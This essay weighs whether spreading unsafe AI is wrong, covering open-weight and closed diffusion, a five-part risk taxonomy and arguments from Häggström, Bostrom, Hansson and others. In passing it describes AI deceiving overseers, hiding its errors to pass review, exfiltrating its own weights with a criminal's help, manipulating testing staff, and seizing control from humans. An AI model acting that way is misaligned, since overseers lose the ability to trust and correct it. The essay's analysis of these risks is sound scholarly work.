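# Is It Wrong to Spread Unsafe AI? How the Answer Depends on the Risk

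## What spreading AI means and how the argument is built

The diffusion of artificial intelligence (AI) is the process by which more people and institutions come to use AI systems, hold copies of them or hand decisions over to them. The word comes from the general study of technology, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Culbreth (2026) cites in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, uses it to mean simply the widespread adoption of new technologies. Most of the AI now spreading is generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. Generative AI is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that a developer has tuned by training on data.

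People use AI systems for study, work and medical questions. These systems also give false advice, help criminals and sometimes act against their instructions. Some people conclude that spreading them is wrong until they are safe. Others favour wide access because it does good and prevents a few people from controlling the technology. Still others would spread some capabilities and hold back the rest. Much of the disagreement arises because people are thinking of different kinds of spread and different dangers.

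### Four forms of spread

The most familiar form of spreading AI is more people using closed models. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it only through a service. The developer decides which countries and customers to serve, what to charge and which requests the model should refuse. Each person then decides whether to sign up. If something goes wrong, the developer can review how people have used the model, change it for everyone at once or cut off an account.

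OpenAI said in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from just over 900 million in February, and more than 100 million paying subscribers, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. The best-known estimate for generative AI as a whole is older. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used it in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. Microsoft extrapolates from usage data on its own platforms, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The estimate also counts everyone who used a product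 during the period equally, whether they asked one question or work with AI all day.

A developer can instead publish the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then download this open-weight model, run it and modify it, and nobody can recall the copies. ("Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), checked sixteen notable releases and found that none included the training-data information required by the standard definition of open source.) The developer makes this decision for everyone, and its motive may be commercial. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, demand overwhelmed its computers within three days. Publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model, which, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, could spread it far beyond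 Moonshot's own computers. A government could forbid such releases, but Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and, by Mozilla's account, decided against it.

How much capability this spreads depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and estimates of that gap differ. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a common index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates longer gaps. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an open-weight Chinese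 model from June 2026 matched a closed American one from December 2025. In April, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

The choice of tests probably explains part of this. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are less likely to have leaked into training data. Three to eight months seems a fair range for overall ability, and Barry's estimate for hacking, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, falls within it. Developers' unreleased models may be further ahead. Still, if the pattern holds, people will be able to download models that can do most of what only closed models can do today within about a year.

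Institutions also spread AI by building it into their routines. An employer, a hospital board or a ministry makes the decision, and the people affected may never use the system or know that it exists. This goes furthest with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as sending messages or changing files. OpenAI claimed more than two million business customers in July 2026, CTV News reported, and in December it opened Dots, an agent that stays on all the time, to ordinary paying subscribers. User counts don't measure most of this, because an office can have the same forty people logged in as last year and leave ten times as many decisions to the software. Building AI into routines can also create abilities that nobody tested. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the tools and software around a model can make it markedly more capable, and that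 developers cannot predict all the ways in which outsiders will combine them.

AI may also spread to countries where few people have it. In the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 14.1% in the Global South, and the northern share was growing nearly twice as fast. Governments have more say here than elsewhere, since they control exports of advanced chips and decide what to buy or admit. Their policies can also change. The US Commerce Department issued a Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025 and rescinded it in May under a new administration. Export and open release can go together. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa, whom a closed service could not reach, who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal because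 the model is small enough to run on the phone.

The people who make these decisions are often not the ones in danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged users and the general public most vulnerable, and developers and governments most responsible.

### Five kinds of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts the dangers into four groups by who or what is at fault. In misuse, a person deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, for instance by having it help attack a power grid. In misalignment, the system knowingly does what its developer did not intend, such as giving answers that survive human checking although it has the information to tell that they are false. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, and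 includes biases that a model has merely absorbed in training. In a mistake, neither the person nor the system aims at harm. For example, an agent running the grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs repair. In structural risks, the harm arises from many people, organisations and AI systems together, so correcting any one of them would not have prevented it.

The definitions of misuse and misalignment can stay the same, except that misalignment here also covers aims that a system's users did not intend. The category of mistakes needs to be broader. Shah and colleagues consider only harm severe enough to damage humanity, and they leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering makes such disasters unlikely. An ethical judgement about spreading AI has to include mistakes, because small errors add up across a billion weekly users. The third kind of risk is therefore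 everyday harm to users and bystanders, such as wrong medical advice, a chatbot that reinforces a user's delusions, or faulty software that rejects a job application.

The structural group is better split into power concentration and the gradual effects of mass adoption, because wider spread may increase one while reducing the other. Power concentration means that a few people, firms or states gain control that others can no longer check. The gradual effects are harms that build up as a whole society comes to rely on AI. Goemans and colleagues give two examples: monoculture, where a single model becomes so dominant that its subtle flaws turn up everywhere, and cascading failure, where agents in a connected system such as a financial market set off reactions in one another.

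These categories can overlap. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the developer's computers, which would involve both misalignment and misuse.

### The argument in numbered steps

The case against spreading AI can now take a standard form:

1. AI systems are unsafe in some respect.
2. Wider spread increases the expected harm that follows from this.
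3. Neither the benefits of wider spread nor the drawbacks of the alternatives outweigh that added harm.
4. So spreading AI systems is wrong.

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all of them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 injuries counts the same as ten certain injuries. The second premise is then a claim about a difference:

expected harm with wider spread − expected harm without it > 0

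The conclusion also relies on the moral principle that it is wrong to increase expected harm without enough benefit to make up for it. Some would set a stricter standard and deny that benefits to one person can make up for danger to another who never agreed to it.

The weak point in the argument is the word "unsafe", whose meaning changes with the risk.

| Risk | What "unsafe" means | What wider spread could do |
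|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The system helps people who intend harm, because its safeguards fail or someone has removed them | Equip more attackers, and more defenders |
| Misalignment | The system pursues aims that nobody meant it to have | Add little if the danger starts inside the developer's own computers; add more if users give the system tools and permissions |
| Everyday harm | The system is unreliable, or bad for the person using it | Multiply the harm roughly in step with use, and the benefits with it |
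| Power concentration | The system may work perfectly; the danger lies in who controls it | Lower the risk if independent copies multiply; raise it if everyone becomes a customer of the same firm |
| Gradual effects | Each single use may be harmless, but the total is not | Change little at first, then a great deal once most institutions depend on a few models |

The argument has to be made separately for each risk, and it can succeed for one and fail for another. A model that does exactly what its user tells it would be safe as far as misalignment goes, but about the worst model to release as far as misuse goes. If it also never made an error, it would cause less everyday harm, but a government that had the only copy would be more dangerous. So a person who supports the first premise with a chatbot's bad medical advice, and the second with the fear that terrorists will get help with a weapon,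 has switched from one risk to another.

The form of spread also matters. Adding a hundred million subscribers to one closed service has nearly the opposite effect on power concentration from adding a hundred million people who run their own open-weight models, though user counts would not show the difference.

### Compared with what

The second premise is true or false only once someone names the alternative. Three common alternatives are a world without AI, a world in which a few firms or governments keep it to themselves, and a world in which it spreads more slowly.

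The same finding can mean quite different things depending on the baseline. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison. Compared with a world where people have only those closed models, this suggests some marginal risk, meaning harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. We learn much less from the test about the risk compared with a world with no AI, because CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a textbook might have been just as useful.

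A smaller decision shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a rural clinic is considering an AI adviser, a program that reads a patient's symptoms and advises the nurse. The clinic could subscribe to a closed model or download an open-weight one. It could also let the program act as an agent and renew prescriptions by itself. If the clinic is in a country with few doctors and little AI, the purchase is also a case of export. The patients would bear the consequences of the manager's decision.

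All five risks appear, at very different sizes. A thief could use the program to access patient records (misuse). The program might hide its own errors to score well in a review (misalignment), or miss a case of appendicitis (everyday harm). Its supplier might come to hold the medical records of half the country (power concentration), and nurses who rely on the program for ten years may lose the skill to notice when it is wrong (gradual effects). The clinic can measure how often the program misses appendicitis. Its own purchase adds little to the supplier's power, though ten thousand such purchases would increase that power noticeably.

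For the everyday harm some invented numbers will do. The clinic sees 1,000 patients a year, and its nurses now give harmful advice to 6 in every 100. With today's adviser the figure would be 5, and with a version due after another year of testing it would be 2. Over three years the harmful cases come to:

- 180 if the clinic never adopts AI;
- 150 if it adopts today's adviser and keeps it;
- 100 if it waits a year for the tested version;
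- 90 if it adopts now and switches when the tested version arrives.

If the clinic adopts the program now and keeps it, it will have 30 fewer cases than with no AI, but 50 more than if it waits. If only a large city hospital had the program, the clinic's total would stay at 180 cases, and the benefit would go to patients who could afford to travel to the hospital.

Adopting early does harm only if the clinic can't switch later. If it can, adopting early beats waiting by 10 cases. The clinic could lose that option if it signs a long contract or if staff stop checking the program's advice. The supplier of a closed service may switch everyone overnight, while a downloaded model stays the same until someone at the clinic replaces it.

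## The case that spreading unsafe AI is wrong

The people who object most strongly to spreading AI worry that an AI system could take control of the world from humans and perhaps kill everyone. A clinic that adopts a poor AI adviser can count the adviser's mistakes and change the program, but after a takeover nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, starts with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives, and the bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström thinks Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, faced a similar choice in August 2025 over whether to release GPT-5, the company's next model. Releasing it would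 give millions of customers a useful product, but with some chance of a disaster vastly greater than that benefit.

Häggström gives three reasons to take the disaster seriously. A machine could in principle be far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain power. Developers may build such a machine soon. Unless they make sure that its goals match human ones, it may pursue other goals at our expense. It would not need a robot body, because it could act through the internet or get people to act for it. Häggström is most confident in the first claim and says the timing is open to reasonable debate. He bases the third claim on theory and on experiments in which existing systems misbehaved despite their developers' efforts.

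He also concedes that the two cases differ. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might also kill eight billion people instead of four. The driver also at least asks his passengers first. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver.

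That argument is convincing about the unknown odds and the missing permission, but less so about the stakes. Suppose everyone in the car, and everyone on Earth, has 40 years left to live. A 1% chance of death then takes 146 days of expected life from each person, and nobody would trade that for five minutes. If the people who bear the risk also get the benefit, the jump is no worse for each passenger when there are eight billion of them than when there are four. Whether the risk is worth taking then depends on what each person gets in return, and a technology that cured several major diseases might be worth 146 days to most people. But GPT-5 was not such a technology, and extinction would also destroy much that people care about beyond their own lives.

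OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month. The fact that humanity survived doesn't show that the release was right. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes an engineer who lets a single very heavy load cross a bridge without reinforcing it, at a 50% risk of collapse. Even if the bridge holds, most people would say that she acted wrongly.

### Who has to prove what

Since nobody knows the odds, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. Häggström puts it on developers, who he says should show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they deploy it. He compares their present conduct with the first nuclear test, in July 1945, which went ahead despite some uncertainty about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The three physicists who studied this found it very unlikely, but wrote that further work was highly desirable. In 2023,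 OpenAI likewise released GPT-4, reporting that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that the risk needed further research.

An example from Hansson makes the demand look reasonable. You check a revolver carefully, find it empty and say that you know it is unloaded. Someone then points it at your head and asks to pull the trigger. You can sensibly refuse, although your evidence hasn't changed, because being wrong would now be much worse.

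Critics can demand too much proof, though. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Aaronson recalled the campaigners of the 1970s and 1980s who were certain they were saving the world from nuclear power. By his account, they made it so slow and expensive to build that countries burned more fossil fuel instead, which helped cause the climate crisis. Refusing a technology can therefore be risky too. But a country that wrongly rejected reactors can still build them later, though too late for the people killed by air pollution in the meantime, whereas extinction would be irreversible. If AI could cause extinction, its developers should have to prove that it is safe. In practice this would amount to a ban for now, since Häggström thinks current safety tests cannot provide that proof.

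### One chance in a million

Some risks are too small to bother about. Häggström would not object to a release that had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, because he probably runs a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe each time he crosses a street. So there must be a line somewhere above that, and he tries one in a million:

8,000,000,000 people × 0.000001 = 8,000 expected deaths

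He considers 8,000 expected deaths a lot for one technical product, but he doesn't conclude that the number alone makes such a release wrong, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can justify almost anything. The classic example is Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. A similar problem arises here if we count future people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could still live on this planet, which would raise the expected deaths from 8,000 to 10 billion. Some of his larger estimates, which allow for settling other galaxies, produce trillions of expected deaths even at a risk of 10⁻³⁰, so taking this reasoning literally would rule out even crossing a street.

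The argument would prove too much if Häggström rested his case on the 8,000 expected deaths. For each of eight billion people with 40 years left to live, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 21 minutes of life, and a mildly useful product could make up for that. The usual defence of expected values is also weaker for extinction. Hansson points out that they work well for something like seat belts. If a seat-belt law lowers the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred more people will survive each year, because accidents are numerous enough for chance to even out. Extinction can happen only once, so this averaging doesn't apply.

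But Häggström puts the risk from current AI development well into double-digit percentages, far above one in a million. At 10%, the expected loss would be 800 million lives, or four years for every person alive. That is alarming without a Pascal-style appeal to tiny probabilities or any concern for future generations. He considers it impractical to bring future people into the argument anyway if AI threatens to kill us and our families by 2030.

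The dispute is therefore largely about estimates. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million can share all of Häggström's moral views and still reject his conclusion. He doesn't derive his own figure from anything, but it isn't an eccentric judgement. He reports that Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25% in 2023. Both figures cover the whole course of AI development, and any one release could account for a far smaller share of the risk.

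### The Faust parameter

Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, if they have answers. He named it after the scholar in the legend who trades his soul for knowledge. He confesses that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

Häggström describes this 2% a little differently, as the risk below which Aaronson sees no good reason to halt AI development, and he attributes it to the hope that AI will save us from other threats. Aaronson does voice that hope in the same post, but he gives 2% as the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge. That risk seems high if the aim is to save us from other threats. A contributor to *How reasonable is taking extinction risk*, a discussion on LessWrong, thinks that literal extinction from any other cause is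 vanishingly unlikely for the foreseeable future. If so, AI can hardly save us from extinction, though it might prevent lesser catastrophes.

In Aaronson's version, you also take the risk only once, for a single reward. Häggström warns against treating the parameter as a limit for each new model. If Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take it again with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and his competitors may do the same with their models. Aaronson's examples of what a future model might work out range from the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, to the quantum theory of gravity. These answers need not all come from the same model, which makes it tempting to keep taking the risk.

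With a risk *p* at each release, the chance of surviving *n* releases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

At *p* = 0.02, this is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, each release could carry a risk of at most about 0.058%, or one in 1,700.

The formula is correct only if the risks are independent and stay the same, and neither is likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory hall with three safety valves, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire could destroy them together. The dangers of AI models built by similar methods are probably linked too, but this lowers the total risk, because one bad release is enough for disaster, whereas all three valves would have to fail. Suppose there is a 2% chance that current methods produce lethal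 models and a 98% chance that they never do. The first release then carries the whole 2% risk, and if it goes well, the other 34 add none.

A less extreme assumption leaves room for learning. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that every release carries a 4% risk and that none carries any. The first release has a 2% risk, as before. But each safe release is some evidence for the optimistic view, and the chance of surviving all 35 is 62% instead of 49%. After 35 safe releases, the risk of the next one would be about 0.8%.

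Safe releases may teach us little about the next one if each model is more capable than the last. Häggström thinks that we have avoided disaster so far mostly because models have been too weak to cause one. If the first release carried a risk of one in 10,000 and the risk doubled each time, the tenth would carry a risk of about 5%, as much as the previous nine combined, and those nine safe releases would have given almost no warning. The figure of 35 is therefore not a forecast. But Häggström's advice holds under any of these assumptions. The total risk people are willing to accept has to cover every release by every company.

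### Risks that other people choose for you

Adding up expected deaths also leaves out who endangers whom. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance of death each. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, but a reasonable manager might still refuse to expose one man to such a high risk.

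Hansson therefore begins with a right. Other people may not expose you to a risk unless something overrides your right against it. Something often must, since anyone who drives through your town endangers you slightly. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability has to be before the right gives way, and Hansson finds no principled answer in theories of rights. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, calls the puzzles that this right creates notorious. Hansson's way forward is to look for the conditions under which one person may expose another to risk, and he tries out a series of rules:

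1. The total benefits must outweigh the risk. This would let a factory poison its neighbours if everyone else gained enough.
2. The exposed person herself must gain more than she risks. This would stop nearly all traffic, because most strangers' car journeys do nothing for her.
3. Failing that, she must belong to a system in which several people bear the same risk, and the system must benefit her on balance. Now people may drive, but they can't exchange different kinds of risk. She might live near a factory whose goods she never buys, while someone else lives near the one that supplies her.
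4. The risk must be part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This covers both factories, but also a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society.
5. That system must also be equitable, so that she gets a fair share of its advantages.

The fifth rule, which Hansson offers as a preliminary proposal, is demanding when applied to the spread of AI. If the total extinction risk were 2%, each person with 40 years to live would lose nearly ten months of expected life and would have to gain at least as much in return. A lawyer who works with AI all day may feel that she does. A farmer without a phone bears the same risk and gains little, unless AI helps to produce medicines or crops that reach him. Microsoft estimates that generative AI use is far more common in the Global North than in the Global South.

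Hansson's rule can therefore also be used to argue for spreading AI more widely. If companies will build dangerous models regardless, the farmer is better off with a share of the benefits than without one. Sharing the benefits would make the system fairer but no safer, and if the risk were high enough, no share would be large enough to make up for it.

### Consent and domination

Altman has sought informed consent from few if any of the eight billion people concerned. A surgeon needs a patient's consent, but a patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else's, whereas nobody can opt out of a risk to the whole planet. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore give each person a veto. Hansson observes that people could then block one another's cars and coal fires until society came to a standstill. Häggström accepts this and concludes that informed consent doesn't suit engineering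 projects on such a scale.

He asks instead for collective consent, given through democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. He sees neither condition met at present. He thinks companies would need such a mandate even if there were no risk of extinction, because their plans would transform work and the rest of society. The views of their own staff are no substitute for that mandate. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, describes the moral beliefs of employees at AI companies as far from representative, with many leaning towards the utilitarian aim of maximising total wellbeing.

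Aaronson is less persuaded by the demand for permission. He points out that nobody authorised the entrepreneurs who introduced the printing press, electric power or cars, and asks what right anyone has to take generative AI away from people who want it. This argument works for AI that is only as disruptive as those inventions, but not for AI that could kill everybody, which the printing press could not do.

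If the question were put to a vote, it is unclear who should take part, since the leading companies are American but Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk. Voters might also accept the risk. In an exchange on Häggström's newsletter, one participant considers a 99% chance of thousand-year lives well worth a 1% risk of extinction, and warns against taking the result of a referendum for granted. The other replies that it is wishful thinking to put the risk at 1%, or even at 20%.

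Another explanation of why it is wrong to expose people to a risk without asking them is that it can put them under someone else's power. In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One couple, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part in the trial. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, think these residents had a just complaint even though the cars did not injure them. Their paper draws on republican political theory (unrelated to the American party), in which a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power over her. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Similarly, those who impose a risk dominate the people exposed to it when those people depend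 on them for safety, cannot easily get away, and have no control over their decisions.

In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply this idea by asking who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. A robotaxi's passengers depend on its developer, but it does not dominate them, because they chose to ride and it is accountable to them. The developer does dominate pedestrians and other drivers. They did not choose to be exposed to the risk, they can do little to keep the cars off their roads except campaign for a ban, and the developer decides how much danger they face within the limits set by traffic law.

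Douglas and colleagues do not discuss extinction, but the distinction applies to it too. People who subscribe to a chatbot are like the passengers. Patients whose hospital uses AI without telling them are like the pedestrians, and so is everyone who would die if a model caused a catastrophe. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over the users and makes an irreversible decision for bystanders.

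The complaint about domination doesn't depend on any estimate of the risk, and its remedy differs from the remedy for extinction risk. A company that made its models ten times safer on its own initiative would still be deciding for everyone. Laws that let the public stop a release, or hold the company to account for it, would reduce the domination even if the danger stayed the same. Such laws alone would not satisfy people who worry about extinction, because they want the danger to shrink.

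### Predicting from the technology alone

The extinction argument depends on a prediction, and in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* the philosopher Lazar (2025) warns against basing such predictions on technological determinism. He describes this as the belief that one can reliably foresee a technology's overall results from its internal properties. This belief ignores the institutions the technology has to work with and the many ways people will repurpose it. Lazar considers much of the theory of extinction risk from AI explicitly deterministic. Some writers made similar predictions that the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers, and others later predicted that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions by itself. In both cases the results were more complicated.

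Häggström is partly open to this criticism. His three claims are about what a machine could do and what goals it might have. He says little about what could stop it, such as rival AI systems, security services or an early failure that frightens governments into action, so it is hard to see how he arrives at a double-digit percentage. But he says only that a misaligned system *may* put its own goals first. To justify asking for proof of safety, he needs to show only a serious chance of disaster, which is a much weaker claim than the certainty Lazar objects to.

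Lazar wants ethicists to work ahead of events but within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that we can understand from today's AI and institutions. He wants them to ask which features of a system make particular harms more likely. He credits this kind of work with limiting the harm from carelessly applied machine learning. Researchers showed early on that it would discriminate against minorities, and as a result the damage has been smaller than people familiar with their findings might have feared. He suspects that even AI capable of transforming every part of society lies within the horizon, since it will probably resemble present systems and come from the same companies.

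He also points out that most new technologies take years to reach the public, which leaves time to notice problems. But because so much of society already runs on software from companies that develop or finance AI, a new model can reach billions of people through an update. This is a reason to be cautious about rapid spread in particular, and it applies to ordinary harms as much as to extinction.

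### Building, releasing and spreading

Häggström begins with the decision to release GPT-5, but concludes that it is morally impermissible to build ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill us all. He focuses on building rather than release because staff have to run a model to test it, and a dangerous enough model could manipulate them before any customer had seen it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also starts from the decision to build, and treats the question of whether to create general AI at all as prior to that of how to make it safe.

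Building, releasing and spreading AI are separate acts. A company might build a dangerous model and keep it to itself, or release it to a few hundred vetted users without spreading it more widely. A ministry that buys a million subscriptions to a year-old chatbot spreads AI without building or releasing any. Suppose that building a certain model carries a 10% risk of extinction even if it never leaves the company, and that releasing it raises the risk to 10.1%. Nearly all of the danger comes from building the model, but releasing it would still be a grave matter, because the extra 0.1 of a percentage point would mean eight million expected deaths.

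But Häggström gives no reason to think that the extra risk is 0.1 of a point, or even above zero. It could even be negative, because the public finds faults that testers miss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, engineers tested airbags on dummies of many sizes before car makers introduced them on a large scale around 1990. The airbags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers made them safer by studying real accidents. For that to work with AI, people have to survive the first serious accident, and the developer has to be able to change the product afterwards, which it can't do with a model that people have already downloaded.

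His argument therefore counts far more clearly against building the technology than against the ministry's million subscriptions. But Häggström lists market incentives among the reasons companies press on, along with the thought that someone else would build it anyway, and he regards these as explanations for their conduct, not excuses. A person who accepts his argument could object that the ministry's purchase helps pay for future models, even if the chatbot itself were harmless.

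## The case for spreading AI widely

If the ministry turns down the million subscriptions, a million people go without whatever help the chatbot would have given them. People who favour wide access point first to such losses. They also say that nobody has good enough evidence to justify restrictions, that strong defences protect a society better than keeping AI scarce, and that scarcity leaves too much power with the few who own the technology. A person can accept any one of these four arguments and reject the others.

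### The harm done by withholding

Rejecting an AI system because it makes mistakes can also do harm. In the invented example of the rural clinic, rejecting the system would have led to 30 more harmful cases over three years.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give two real examples: resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. If the cars are safer, keeping them out of Chandler exposes its residents to more danger, even though the residents never agreed to share their streets with them. Similarly, a tenant who faces eviction and can't afford a lawyer has to choose between a chatbot and no advice, and a pupil whose parents can't pay for a tutor faces much the same choice.

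Governments can cause such losses by being slow to adopt AI. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, observe that tax and welfare rules are so complicated that people already ask chatbots about them, while cautious governments offer little such help themselves. Haste can also do harm. New York City launched a chatbot after evidently inadequate testing, and it told businesses to break the law. Bad advice can be worse than none, so the argument depends on how good the help is, which trials in clinics and schools can measure.

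Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. That may excuse a company that never builds a legal chatbot, but it is a weaker excuse for a government that bans one, because the ban stops a company from helping people who want its help.

The argument compares the everyday harm AI does with the everyday harm people suffer without it. It does not apply to misuse, since a model that can write a tenant a good letter to a landlord can also write a good letter for a fraudster. It also supports giving people access to AI help more than giving them the model's weights, because a closed service can advise the tenant, though not a farmer without an internet connection.

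### Lives lost to delay

The largest claim about the harm of waiting concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, which nobody has built yet. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk would be worth taking to prevent most of these deaths. He assumes that superintelligence could find treatments that keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. He therefore compares developing it to surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette, because the patient may die on the operating table but will soon die without the operation.

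In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If they died only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, they would have about 1,400. Suppose that launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on superintelligence curing ageing. If it gave people only 20 more years, the limit would fall to 33%.

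Bostrom also considers delaying the launch, and works out how long to wait while researchers reduce the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth each year. A year's delay then saves about 2 people in every 100 from being killed by AI. But in Bostrom's model, 2.5 in every 100 die of other causes during that year, and 2 of them would have survived if the launch had gone ahead. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and his formula gives a best delay of about eight months. The best delay rises to about two and a half years if the risk halves every year, and falls to zero if the risk shrinks by only 1% a year.

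But a death rate of 2.5% is too high for a short delay. It would mean 200 million deaths a year, while 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. The rate is too high because Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people with 40 years left will die towards the end of that period. With the actual death rate, the best delay in the first example is around ten years instead of eight months.

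The correction matters less in his more elaborate models. There he assumes that researchers learn fastest once they can study the finished system, so most of the safety gains come early in a pause. He sums up the resulting policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had the capability, then wait months or a few years before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by pushing the work into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

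All these calculations count only people alive today. Bostrom notes that his own work from 2003 showed that even very long delays could be best if future generations count too. In an online preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that an overall judgement would have to take other important factors into account. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this disclaimer inadequate. He complains that Bostrom ignores what people want apart from their own wellbeing, such as a future for humanity, and never mentions consent. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000.

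Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off is a reason to launch sooner, because the old and the sick have the least time to wait and the poor have the least to lose. This partly answers the complaint that the poor would bear the risk without a fair share of the benefits. But his figures assume that everyone gets the treatments, and he largely leaves aside the question of who benefits. If only one person in ten got them, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the acceptable risk would still be 77%, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives without getting the treatments.

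Bostrom's argument is therefore about when to build advanced AI and has little bearing on how widely to share it. One laboratory could keep the system on its own computers and still publish the cures. He gives people a reason to accept some risk of misalignment, but his argument does not reduce that risk. The ministry's year-old chatbots would also save none of the lives he has in mind.

### Permission by default

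Häggström wants developers to prove that a model is safe before they release it, but Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop a release. Brooks used to lead public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the open image model Stable Diffusion. He would let developers publish powerful open-weight models unless a model poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Regulators would have to weigh proven risks against the benefits, and could not restrict a model because of a frightening estimate that nobody has much confidence in. The less burdensome measures need not involve the model. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and suppliers can control the ingredients for weapons.

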